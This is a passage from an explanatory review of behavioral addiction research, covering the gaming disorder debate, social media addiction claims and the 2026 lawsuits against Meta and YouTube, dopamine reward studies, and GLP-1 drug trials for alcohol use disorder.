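Gaming is the one activity in this group that ICD-11 classifies as an addiction, and the WHO's plan to add it divided researchers. In 2017, Aarseth and 25 other scholars published an open letter, *Scholars' open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder proposal*, asking the WHO to withdraw it. They argued that:

- much of the research was of low quality
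- the proposed disorder leaned too heavily on criteria for drugs and gambling
- researchers did not agree on its symptoms
- a diagnosis would feed a moral panic and stigmatize millions of healthy players, most of them young

Prause was among the signatories, as was Daniel Kardefelt-Winther.

Billieux instead joined several of the WHO's advisers in a reply, *Functional impairment matters in the screening and diagnosis of gaming disorder* (2017). They argued that the proposed diagnosis already excludes healthy enthusiasts by requiring significant impairment, usually over at least 12 months. A teenager who plays for five hours a day but keeps up with school, sleep and friends would not qualify. This was consistent with Billieux's criticism of overpathologizing, which was aimed at questionnaires that count signs of enthusiasm as symptoms.

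Hans-Jürgen Rumpf and a large group of clinicians and public health researchers also argued on practical grounds, in *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (2018), that patients were already asking for help and that many health systems would not pay for it without a diagnosis. They thought a clear definition would protect healthy players from careless labeling. Their opponents suspected that many of these patients were depressed or anxious and were gaming to cope, in which case treating the gaming would miss the cause. Rumpf's group answered that people with drug addictions often have other disorders too, and the WHO kept the diagnosis.

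Gaming disorder is rare under strict criteria. For *Internet Gaming Disorder*, Przybylski, Weinstein and Murayama (2017) surveyed nearly 19,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. Between 0.3% and 1.0% of the general population might have qualified for a diagnosis under the provisional DSM-5 criteria when distress was also required. More than two-thirds of players reported no symptoms. In *Global prevalence of gaming disorder*, Stevens, Dorstyn and colleagues (2021) pooled 53 studies from 17 countries and estimated a prevalence of 3%, which fell to about 2% among the studies with the best sampling.

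Even a small percentage can be a lot of people, because so many play games. If 0.5% of a billion players had the disorder, five million people would have it. False positives are also an even bigger problem than for food addiction, because the disorder is rarer. If 1% of players have it, a questionnaire that detects all of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce about five false alarms for every real case.

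In a 2021 study by Castro-Calvo and colleagues, an international panel of experts judged that loss of control and continued gaming despite harm were useful for diagnosis, but that tolerance was not. A player who spends more and more time on a game may simply be getting better at it, or have reached a part that takes longer. ICD-11 leaves tolerance out, so its criteria are better on this point.

### Social media

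Neither manual recognizes an addiction to social media, so researchers mostly use questionnaires modeled on other addictions. One common scale has six items, one for each of Griffiths's criteria. Another has nine items that resemble the provisional criteria for gaming. The World Health Organization's European office reported in 2024 that 11% of adolescents in its survey met the nine-item scale's threshold for problematic use, which is six symptoms. Satchell and colleagues were parodying this kind of scale, though that threshold is stricter than the rule that classified 69% of their sample as addicted.

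People often call themselves addicted without having many of the symptoms. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood tested this in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025). In a representative sample of 380 adult Instagram users in the United States, 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% had enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood think most of the others who called themselves addicted have a strong habit of opening the app automatically when they pick up the phone or have a spare moment. A habit can be annoying and hard to change without involving craving or serious harm.

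Calling heavy use an addiction may also do harm. In an experiment with 824 users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed themselves more. Constant talk of addiction could therefore make a habit feel harder to break than it is.

The gap between 18% and 2% is large, but the 2% represents only about eight people, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high. The participants were adults, while the public worries mostly about teenagers. The symptom scale is itself a questionnaire with borrowed criteria, and it can't prove that the eight people are addicted or that the rest are not. Still, the study is a good reason to distrust surveys that just ask people whether they are addicted, and Grubbs's research on pornography is another.

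Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, takes a middle position, which Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes at length. She thinks "maybe addiction is the right word" for the small number of people who can't stop using social media even though it seriously impairs their lives, but not for the vast majority. She says calling ordinary users addicts weakens the case against the companies, because it turns a complaint about design into a diagnosis of the user. Techdirt, a technology site that opposes the lawsuits, uses her remarks against them, but she says the narrower claim about a few badly affected children has driven the legal action.

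### The Los Angeles trial

The dispute over the word "addiction" reached a jury in early 2026. A 20-year-old woman named Kaley, identified in court papers as K.G.M., had sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, she said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that likes and notifications gave her an emotional "rush" that kept her on her phone all day. She blamed the platforms for contributing to depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap, which makes Snapchat, settled with her before the trial.

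Her lawyers had to argue about design because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law of 1996, protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. They focused on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keep videos and posts coming without the user having to ask. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the companies objected many times that the questions were straying into content. In practice, design and content are hard to separate, because an endless feed would not hold people's attention for long if they didn't want to see the posts.

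Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in February that he did not believe people could be clinically addicted to social media. Ortutay (2026) calls the question of addiction "a key pillar of the case". Mosseri preferred the term "problematic use", which Newsday (2026) reports he defined as "someone spending more time on Instagram than they feel good about", and he agreed that this happens. PBS reports that Kaley's lawyer confronted him with a podcast interview from a few years earlier in which he had said the opposite about addiction. Mosseri answered that he had probably been using the word loosely. Luciano-Adams (2026) notes that his testimony contrasted with that of an addiction expert who had appeared the day before.

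Mosseri's distinction is real, and many of the skeptics would accept it. But his definition of problematic use is far broader than the one researchers use, because it requires only regret. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 45% of American teenagers said they spent too much time on social media, so by Mosseri's definition nearly half of them might be problematic users. The definition also leaves out the people the dispute is mainly about, who have lost control and come to serious harm.

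The companies' lawyers argued that Kaley's troubles came mainly from her family history, difficulties at home and at school, and learning disabilities. They said she had turned to social media to cope. Meta said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause, but one former therapist testified that activity on the platforms could "make or break her mood". The coping argument resembles Kardefelt-Winther's exclusion and has the same weakness, because a person can use a product to cope and be worse off for it.

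In March, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and had failed to warn users of the dangers. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and, after finding that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud", another $3 million in punitive damages. The jurors were not unanimous, but California does not require civil juries to be.

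The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too.

### New Mexico, the states and the later test cases

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated state law on child exploitation, and it set a penalty of $375 million. That case was more about child safety than addiction. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) later gave the combined penalty for harms to children as $942 million, without explaining the difference. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about privacy and other matters, which has no bearing on addiction.

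Kaley's case was a bellwether, a test case meant to help both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. More than 3,000 of these claims are before the California state courts and over 3,000 more are in a federal proceeding (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). No jury has decided a second case yet. A 15-year-old from Florida who was due in court in July settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta, which paid him nothing (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). His lawyers mentioned his worries about a long trial.

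In August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland. They were the first of 29 states to try claims that the company had broken their consumer protection laws, and the trial also covered a federal law against collecting children's data without permission. Bansal (2026), in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, explains that the jury was only advisory and that the judge would have made the final decision. Meta settled before she had to, on August 26, a day after Mosseri testified. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* puts the total for the state settlements at up to $18 billion, with $5 billion of it depending on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube.

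The next Los Angeles trial was to combine the claims of two teenagers, K.D.B. from Mississippi and S.J. from Illinois, who blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with S.J. and, a few days later, with K.D.B. after jury selection had begun, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Snap, the last defendant, settled on November 2, two days before opening statements. The first school district chosen for a federal trial also settled with all the companies.

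As of mid-November 2026, a jury has ruled on only one individual claim of addiction, Kaley's. *TikTok Backs School District In MDL Trial Witness Fight* (Atkins, 2026) describes preparations for another school district's trial in the federal proceeding. Cybernews' *Snap settles teen harm lawsuit over Snapchat's addictive features* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test cases to begin in March 2027. Law360's *Meta Set For 2027 Trial In Mass. Social Media Addiction Case* reports that a Massachusetts judge will hear that state's case against Meta without a jury in May 2027.

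The settlements are weak evidence about addiction. They are not admissions of liability, and a company may settle to avoid legal costs, a huge award or embarrassing testimony. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Bansal that the companies have decent defenses, especially on causation, but that these are hard to explain to a jury that dislikes the companies. According to him, the companies are settling even cases they might have won.

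### Why negligence is a different question

The Los Angeles jury did not decide whether social media addiction is a disorder, or whether Kaley met the criteria for one. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, which a company can do even if its product addicts nobody, for example by letting notifications wake children at night. Selling an addictive product is not necessarily negligent either. A morphine maker can sell its product without negligence if it gives proper warnings and doctors control the supply.

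The legal test of causation is also looser than it may sound. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's harm, which in California means more than a remote or trivial factor, but not necessarily the main or only cause. The jury had to find this only more likely than not. A juror could have believed that her family troubles mattered more than Instagram and still have voted against Meta. The finding of malice required stronger proof, but it concerned the companies' conduct, not a diagnosis. The 70/30 split divides responsibility between the two defendants and does not measure either platform's effect on her mental health.

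A jury also hears about only one person. Nobody can observe how Kaley would have turned out without Instagram, which is why researchers estimate causes by comparing groups. Even if the jurors were right about her, their verdict doesn't show how many other users are in the same position. Judges and lawyers chose the test cases from people who had already decided to sue, and most of those cases have now settled. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, compares the bellwether process to statistical sampling and complains that the settlements have removed the data. A series of verdicts would have shown what juries think these claims are worth, but to find out how many users have lost control, researchers would still need to interview a representative sample and check for impairment, as they have begun to do for gaming.

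## What dopamine research shows about rewarding products

Kaley, the plaintiff in the Los Angeles trial, said that likes and notifications gave her a "rush". The popular explanation is that each like, or each potato chip, delivers a "dopamine hit". Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain involved in learning, motivation and movement. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, did much to popularize the phrase in a late 2017 interview. Axios' *Sean Parker Facebook was designed to exploit human vulnerability* (2017) quotes him as saying that the company wanted as much of people's time and attention as possible, so it had to give them "a little dopamine hit every once in a while" through a like or a comment.

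Parker also said that the inventors knew they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology. His statement is useful evidence of what the designers intended, but he is a businessman, not a neuroscientist. He was less sure about the biology, saying "God only knows what it's doing to our children's brains," according to TheWrap's *Sean Parker Slams Facebook for ‘Exploiting a Vulnerability in Human Psychology’*.

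### Reward prediction error

In recordings from monkeys' brains, many dopamine neurons fire faster when a reward is better than expected, hardly change when it is as good as expected, and slow down when it is worse. This suggests something different from the phrase "dopamine hit", which implies a dose of pleasure with every reward. The difference between the reward received and the reward expected is called the reward prediction error. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) call the hypothesis that dopamine signals this error one of the most influential in neuroscience, though not without controversy.

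*Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* gives the usual formula, which in words is

error = reward + γ × value of the next state − value of the present state

The value of a state is the future reward that the brain expects from it. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and reduces the value of rewards that are further away. After each error, the brain adjusts its estimate:

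new value = old value + learning rate × error

Suppose a phone buzzes and its owner then sees a like, worth 1 unit of reward. She is new to the app, so the buzz starts with a value of 0. The learning rate is 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 1 because the wait is short. She can't predict when the phone will buzz, so the value of the moment before a buzz stays at 0.

| Trial | Value of the buzz before the trial | Error at the buzz | Error at the like | Value of the buzz after the trial |
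|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the second trial, for example, the error at the buzz is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because she has gone from expecting nothing to expecting half a unit. The error at the like is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and adding half of that error raises the value of the buzz to 0.75. By the third trial, most of the response has moved from the like to the buzz. If the fourth buzz is for a software update instead of a like, the error is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the neurons fire more slowly.

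If the theory is right, a like that the user fully expects produces almost no dopamine response when it arrives. Real dopamine neurons follow the formula in several respects. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* reports that they respond to cues as well as rewards, and that a late reward causes a dip at the expected time and a burst when it comes.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, proposed in 1993 that dopamine drives "wanting" rather than "liking". Liking is the pleasure of consuming something. Wanting, in their sense, is an urge that a cue triggers, such as the urge to eat when someone who has just had lunch smells a bakery. It differs from an ordinary wish or plan and can conflict with one. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes their view that large, robust brain systems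 produce wanting, while liking depends on smaller, more fragile ones that do not need dopamine.

Some of the best evidence comes from rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. They do not seek food and will starve unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips when a researcher puts sugar water in their mouths.

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), Robinson and Berridge argue that drugs can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system lastingly oversensitive, so that the person wants the drug more and more without liking it more. A similar process might explain why Voon's patients reported more desire for explicit videos but no greater liking. It might also explain why Hall's participants ate more ultra-processed food without finding it more pleasant, although energy density explains that result without any change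 in the brain.

Researchers still disagree about whether dopamine mainly helps the brain learn which rewards to expect or mainly creates the urge to pursue them. It may do both, but under neither theory is it the source of pleasure.

### How PET scans detect dopamine

Researchers can't normally put electrodes in the brains of healthy people, so they often use positron emission tomography (PET). They inject radioactively labeled raclopride, a chemical that attaches to one type of dopamine receptor, and measure how much attaches in the striatum, a deep brain region important for reward and movement. Dopamine competes for the same receptors, so if less raclopride attaches during a task than at rest, they infer that the task released dopamine.

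A burst of dopamine lasts less than a second, but a standard scan combines the signal over about an hour. Only fairly large increases show up, and readings from the same person vary by about 6% between scans. A scan also can't show why dopamine rose, since pleasure, effort, learning and movement could all raise it.

### The video game study

In *Evidence for striatal dopamine release during a video game* (1998), Koepp and colleagues scanned eight men while they learned to steer a tank through a game for money. Raclopride binding fell from baseline, a sign of dopamine release. It fell most in the ventral striatum, the part researchers most often associate with reward, and the drop was larger in the men who played better. The study was the first to show dopamine release during an ordinary human activity.

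*Internet and Gaming Addiction*, a review of brain imaging research, says the fall was similar to that after an injection of amphetamine or methylphenidate. It concludes that gaming is comparable to drug use "from a biochemical level". That is far too much to conclude from eight men who were not addicted to games and who were also earning money, learning a skill and moving their hands. Other PET studies have found signs of dopamine release when people tapped their fingers for no reward (*Striatal dopamine release during unrewarded motor task in human volunteers*) or learned a new movement (*Changes in Striatal Dopamine Release Associated with Human Motor-Skill Acquisition*).

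Later gaming studies are also small and give a less clear picture. *The effects of ecstasy on neurotransmitter systems* describes one that used a related scanning method. Among its eight comparison participants, binding fell by 7–17% after a video game, depending on the brain region, but the fall was statistically significant in only one of four regions. *Just watching the game ain't enough* measured blood flow in the brains of 11 men playing a tank shooter and found that wins and losses both reduced activity in the striatum. Blood flow is not a direct measure of dopamine, so this does not contradict Koepp's result, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that every win floods the reward system.

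### The milkshake study

The best test of the dopamine claim about food is a much larger study by Darcey, Guo and colleagues, with Kevin Hall as senior author. *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (2024; final version in *Cell Metabolism*, March 2025) reports scans of 50 adults at the National Institutes of Health. The participants were 32 years old on average and ranged from lean to severely obese. Each spent about a week on a controlled diet, then had a scan after an overnight fast. They then had five minutes to drink a 418-calorie vanilla milkshake, and a second scan began 30 minutes after they started drinking.

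The researchers had predicted that dopamine would rise, and that it would rise less in people with more body fat, but they found neither effect. Average binding in the striatum was 2.9 both before and after the milkshake (p = 0.62), and the change was not significantly related to body mass index or body fat. By comparison, stimulant drugs typically reduce binding by 10–20%.

Individual results varied widely. Binding fell in 29 people, whom Darcey and colleagues call "responders", and rose in 21. This is weak evidence that people respond in two distinct ways. If the milkshake had no effect and the readings varied only by chance, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three. However, the responders also rated the milkshake as more pleasant (73 out of 100, against 48) and wanted more of it (56 against 26), which would be unlikely if the two groups differed only by chance.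 People with a larger apparent dopamine release also tended to eat more cookies at a later buffet. But these analyses were exploratory, the link with cookies was weak, and across the whole group neither pleasantness nor wanting was significantly correlated with the dopamine response.

Nicole Avena, who worked on Hoebel's sugar experiments with rats, replied with two colleagues in a letter to the journal (Avena, Gold and Gearhardt, *Missed signals*, 2025). They wrote in the subtitle that PET "may fail to capture the addictive potential" of these foods. Avena also told ConsumerAffairs that the lack of a signature on a scan does not invalidate compulsive behavior (*Just how addictive is ultra-processed food?*).

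The criticism of PET is partly justified, because the scan started too late to catch any response to the taste. *Time-dependent assessment of stimulus-evoked regional dopamine release* describes a method that tracks the signal from moment to moment. It detected one response as people received a milkshake and another 15–20 minutes later. If these responses were brief, both would have ended before Darcey's scan began. Darcey and colleagues doubt that they missed much, because nutrients in the gut raise dopamine for hours in rodents. They also analyzed the first 30 minutes of scanning separately and found no sign of a response that faded later, but this could not detect a response that ended before the scan began.

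Several smaller studies did find a response, including a pilot by Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023), *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*. Darcey and colleagues suggest that chance may explain such positive results, which is plausible for studies of seven or ten people. In their own study, everyone had the fasting scan first and there was no comparison drink, so a change over the course of the day could have hidden a small effect. The milkshake also contained only 18 grams of sugar. The researchers excluded people with disordered eating, so the results provide little evidence about those most likely to be addicted to food.

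The study by Darcey and colleagues is good evidence against a dopamine surge as large as a stimulant's in the average eater. AuntMinnie's *What's your brain like on a vanilla milkshake?* quotes them as saying that their results call this mechanism into question but do not imply that such foods are not addictive.

### How drugs differ from food and screens

Drugs differ from food and screens in how they raise dopamine, as well as in how much. Cocaine blocks the molecules that normally clear dopamine away, and amphetamine also pushes more of it out of the neurons, so levels stay high for as long as enough of the drug is present. Food and screens act through the senses, and food also acts through the gut, so the brain's expectations can reduce the response. One hypothesis is that addictive drugs bypass this effect of expectations. If a drug kept the prediction error at 0.5 or more however much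 the user expected, then with a learning rate of 0.5 the value of the cue would rise by at least 0.25 every time and never level off. Real cravings have limits, so this hypothesis can't be a complete explanation.

The speed at which dopamine rises also affects how rewarding a drug feels. Methylphenidate, a common treatment for attention disorders, raises dopamine slowly when taken as a pill. People who misuse it often snort or inject it because a faster rise gives a stronger high. In *Time-varying SUVr reflects the dynamics of dopamine increases during methylphenidate challenges*, Tomasi, Manza and colleagues (2023) use PET to follow these increases over time. The same approach would be useful for studying food.

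A small dopamine response doesn't rule out that a food is addictive. Nicotine reduces raclopride binding by only about 5%, and some studies have found no significant effect, yet cigarettes are highly addictive. Darcey and colleagues say the milkshake's effect may be closer to nicotine's than to a stimulant's.

### Does releasing dopamine make something addictive?

Dopamine release is poor evidence of addictiveness because so many harmless things cause it. *Food Addiction*, a review sympathetic to the idea that food can be addictive, says the dopamine system also reinforces eating, sex and socializing. Researchers have also reported reduced raclopride binding, a sign of dopamine release, during meditation. If nearly all enjoyable activities release dopamine, addictive or not, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, so finding that a product releases dopamine barely changes the odds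 that it is addictive.

Even for drugs, a rise in dopamine can be a misleading sign of the potential for abuse. In *The dopamine theory of addiction*, Nutt, Lingford-Hughes and colleagues discuss a scan in which modafinil, a drug prescribed to keep people awake, increased dopamine. The researchers who did the scan took this as a sign that people might abuse it, but modafinil has caused far less trouble than amphetamine. Addicted people also don't always release more dopamine. *Functional Imaging of Craving* describes a study in which people who abused cocaine had a smaller response to methylphenidate in the striatum than others.

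A study would be more informative if it showed that a product's effect on people's dopamine predicts which of them later lose control of their use, after accounting for how much they enjoy it. Even then, a diagnosis would depend on the person's behavior and the resulting harm.

### Dopamine detox

People who go on a "dopamine detox" or "dopamine fast" give up phones, games, socializing or sometimes food, hoping to reset the brain's response to reward. In interviews for *Males’ Lived Experience with Self-Perceived Pornography Addiction*, 12 of 13 men said they had abstained from pornography or tried to. Several called abstaining "rebooting" the brain, and one said it let the brain recover from "all those doses of dopamine".

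The term "dopamine detox" makes little sense, because dopamine is not a toxin. The brain makes it constantly, and a severe shortage causes the stiffness and slow movement of Parkinson's disease. There is better evidence for the claim that pleasures can desensitize the reward system. People addicted to cocaine have fewer dopamine receptors of one type, and researchers have seen similar changes in rats that binge on sugar. But these findings don't show that ordinary phone use has the same effect or that a weekend without a phone reverses it. *A Literature Review on Holistic Well-Being and Dopamine Fasting* repeats the claim about desensitization but notes critics' objection that dopamine fasting lacks scientific support.

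Prediction error also gives a reason to doubt that abstaining is enough. In the worked example, the buzz had a value of 0.875 after three trials. If the owner locks the phone in a drawer for a month, there are no new errors, so the value stays the same. It falls only when she hears the buzz and gets no reward, which in the example would cut it to about 0.44 in one trial. Real memories fade and the model leaves out a great deal, but it fits the common experience of returning from a break and resuming the old habit within days.

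A break can still help for ordinary reasons, such as more sleep or time to start a different routine. But *Taking a Break* cites a review of 21 digital detox studies whose findings were contradictory on most outcomes. The studies included few long-term follow-ups and little objective measurement of device use.

### Cues and unpredictable rewards

It is still reasonable to argue that some products use the dopamine system to build compulsive habits, and the argument does not depend on large surges. When rewards are unpredictable, prediction errors persist. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) analyze this situation in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*. If half of all buzzes bring a like, the value of a buzz stays around 0.5, so each like produces an error of about +0.5 and each buzz without one produces an error of about −0.5, however long the person has used the app.

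These errors cancel out on average, so they do not by themselves make an unreliable reward more attractive than a reliable one. But they make the habit harder to lose, because someone used to long gaps between likes can't tell whether the likes have stopped or are just delayed, and so keeps checking. Someone who has always received a like will soon notice when the likes stop. Slot machines, which can be addictive, also pay out irregularly.

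In one experiment, people took amphetamine pills in a laboratory and later received an identical-looking placebo there. The placebo reduced raclopride binding in the ventral striatum by 23%, about as much as the drug had (22%). If Robinson and Berridge are right, cues such as the pill's appearance and the laboratory could trigger strong urges in people whose dopamine systems have become oversensitive, even after the pleasure has gone.

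The most direct evidence that dopamine can cause compulsive behavior comes from Parkinson's disease. Some patients begin to gamble uncontrollably while taking drugs that imitate dopamine, and *Dopaminergic and Clinical Correlates of Pathological Gambling in Parkinson’s Disease* reports that lowering the dose often helps. Lowering the dose did not fully help the patient in that paper's case report, who was still gambling four hours a day three years later. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* reports that patients who compulsively took their medication released more dopamine in response to it than other patients did. This supports the idea that some people are more vulnerable, but a drug caused the problem in these patients, and a notification is a much weaker intervention.

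The argument that unpredictable rewards make apps addictive still rests largely on analogy with gambling and drugs. To test it, researchers could randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same number of likes, one on a fixed schedule and the other at unpredictable times. If the second group checked the app more, that would show that unpredictability strengthens the habit. For evidence of addiction, researchers would also need to find that more people in that group tried and failed to cut down, or kept using the app despite serious harm.

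## What GLP-1 drugs show about appetite and reward

Drugs that reduce appetite let researchers test how eating changes when the brain responds differently to food, because people can be randomly assigned to take them. A scan can detect dopamine after a milkshake, but it can't test this. GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) activate the receptor for a gut hormone, and doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. Some patients say they have lost interest in alcohol as well as food, which has encouraged the idea that overeating and addiction work the same way.

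### How the drugs reduce eating

Cells in the intestine release GLP-1 (glucagon-like peptide-1) after a meal, and some neurons in the brainstem also make it. It prompts the pancreas to release insulin, slows the emptying of the stomach and reduces appetite. Its receptors are in the pancreas and gut, on the nerve that carries signals from the gut to the brain, and in brain regions that control hunger. *Exenatide once weekly for alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) also cites evidence of receptors in brain areas involved in reward and addiction. Natural GLP-1 breaks down within minutes, but the drug semaglutide, which activates the same receptors, lasts long enough to be injected weekly. Tirzepatide also activates the receptor for a second gut hormone, GIP.

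In a six-week trial, *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, people on tirzepatide ate 72% fewer calories at an unrestricted lunch than they had at the start. Brain regions that regulate appetite also responded less to fatty, sugary foods than they did in people on a placebo. But people on tirzepatide cut down on protein, fat and carbohydrate by similar proportions, so the drug did not seem to target the foods that Gearhardt considers addictive. Their "cognitive restraint", the deliberate effort to limit eating, did not change either, so they apparently ate less because they wanted less food.

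Patients often say that GLP-1 drugs quiet "food noise", meaning persistent, intrusive thoughts about food. Hayashi, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Food Noise?*, explain it mainly as a strong reaction to food cues. *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and Weight Loss* adds that signals from inside the body can produce it without an outside cue. Researchers have published two questionnaires to measure food noise, but Ortiz-Martínez (2026), in *Food Noise in Obesity*, finds too little evidence that either tracks the effects of treatment. Patients' reports are plausible, but many come from people who knew what they were taking and hoped it would work.

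### Trials in people who drink heavily

Klausen's group in Copenhagen ran the first randomized trial of a GLP-1 drug for alcohol use disorder, using an older drug, exenatide. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues then gave low doses of semaglutide to people who were not trying to drink less (*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, 2025). The Copenhagen group tested the full dose (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, *The Lancet*, 2026). The drug company Altimmune (2026) has announced results for pemvidutide, an experimental drug that activates the receptors for both GLP-1 and another hormone, glucagon.

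| Drug | Participants | Dose | Main outcome | Result compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exenatide | 127 seeking treatment | 2 mg a week for 26 weeks | Heavy drinking days | No significant difference |
| Semaglutide, low dose | 48 not seeking treatment | 0.25 mg a week, then 0.5 mg, for 8 weeks before the test | Alcohol drunk in a laboratory | Lower, with a medium to large effect |
| Semaglutide, full dose | 108 with obesity, seeking treatment | Up to 2.4 mg a week for 26 weeks | Heavy drinking days | Fell by 13.7 percentage points more (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 22.0) |
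| Pemvidutide | 100 with moderate to severe disorder | 2.4 mg a week for 24 weeks | Heavy drinking days per week | Fell by 4.20 days, against 2.75 |

In the Copenhagen trials, a heavy drinking day meant at least 60 grams of alcohol (five Danish standard drinks) for a man or 48 grams (four drinks) for a woman.

The *Lancet* trial provides the best evidence that a GLP-1 drug reduces drinking. People on semaglutide went from about 17 heavy drinking days in 30 to about five, while those on placebo went from 17 to about nine. Both groups were also offered cognitive behavioral therapy, which may explain much of the improvement on placebo. NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026) reports a 41.1% reduction on semaglutide, but that figure is in percentage points. The number of heavy drinking days fell by about 72%.

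The evidence is less clear on how semaglutide compares with existing treatments. About four people had to take it for one more person to drop two levels on the World Health Organization's scale of drinking risk, compared with seven or more for approved medicines. But the confidence interval for semaglutide runs from about two to 30, so it could be much better than the approved medicines or considerably worse.

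Keeping the participants unaware of their treatment was also difficult. They wore blindfolds and listened to music through headphones so that they would not hear the click of the semaglutide pen, but they could still notice nausea or weight loss. Five people left the placebo group after obtaining semaglutide elsewhere. A blood marker of alcohol use supported the participants' reports that they drank less, but it doesn't rule out that some did so because they guessed they were on the drug.

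The exenatide trial found no significant benefit overall, although *GLP-1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* says the drug reduced heavy drinking days, "particularly in obese patients". In an exploratory analysis, heavy drinking days fell by 23.6 percentage points relative to placebo among 30 people with obesity, but rose by 27.5 points among 52 people with a body mass index below 25. Such small subgroups can easily mislead. The *Lancet* trial supports the finding for people with obesity, but it enrolled nobody else, so it can't show whether leaner people would benefit.

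Some participants in the exenatide trial also had brain scans. After 26 weeks, alcohol cues such as pictures produced less activity in the ventral striatum in the exenatide group than in the placebo group. However, the two groups reported about the same craving during the scanning session.

Hendershot and colleagues served people their favorite alcoholic drink in a laboratory. Participants could earn money by waiting up to 50 minutes before starting, and then had two hours to drink as they liked. Semaglutide reduced how much people drank but did not change whether they drank or how long they waited. Outside the laboratory, it reduced craving and the number of drinks on drinking days, but not the number of drinking days. The main laboratory result comes from only 25 people with complete data, partly because some chose not to drink.

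Hedrih's *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (2026) reports that a 2026 trial of semaglutide tablets in 50 people with the disorder who were seeking treatment missed its main target, though participants on the drug had fewer heavy drinking days. CU Anschutz's press release on the trial, *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026), omits the missed target and reports only that some laboratory measures did not change.

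The pemvidutide result looks stronger. In the last four weeks, 42% of people on the drug had no heavy drinking days, compared with 17% on placebo. But these figures come from the drug's manufacturer, Altimmune, and GLP-1 activity may not explain the whole effect because pemvidutide also acts on glucagon receptors. Altimmune presented the results at a medical congress in November and plans to discuss a larger trial with the US Food and Drug Administration in December. Eli Lilly is already running two late-stage trials of another drug, brenipatide (BioSpace's *Altimmune rises as GLP-1/GIP drug curbs heavy drinking in mid-stage study*).

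### Evidence from health records

Health records cover far more people than the trials do. *Associations of semaglutide with incidence and recurrence of alcohol use disorder* draws on the records of 83,825 patients with obesity. Over 12 months, those on semaglutide had a 50–56% lower risk of a new or recurrent diagnosis of alcohol use disorder than those on other obesity drugs.

The two groups may have differed in ways that the records don't capture. People who obtain an expensive new drug may have better insurance or be more determined to improve their health, and doctors may avoid prescribing it to heavy drinkers. Drinking can fall a lot among people who have decided to seek help, as it did in the trials' placebo groups. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes* describes a more careful comparison, between people starting GLP-1 drugs and people on another type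 of diabetes drug. Drinking scores still fell more in the GLP-1 group.

In *Repurposing Semaglutide and Liraglutide for Alcohol Use Disorder* (2024), Lähteenvuo, Tiihonen and colleagues followed people for a median of more than eight years and found that the same people had fewer alcohol-related hospital stays while using a GLP-1 drug than while not using one. But a person who relapses may stop collecting prescriptions, and the relapse would then explain both the gap in treatment and the hospital stay. Lähteenvuo and colleagues say that randomized trials are needed.

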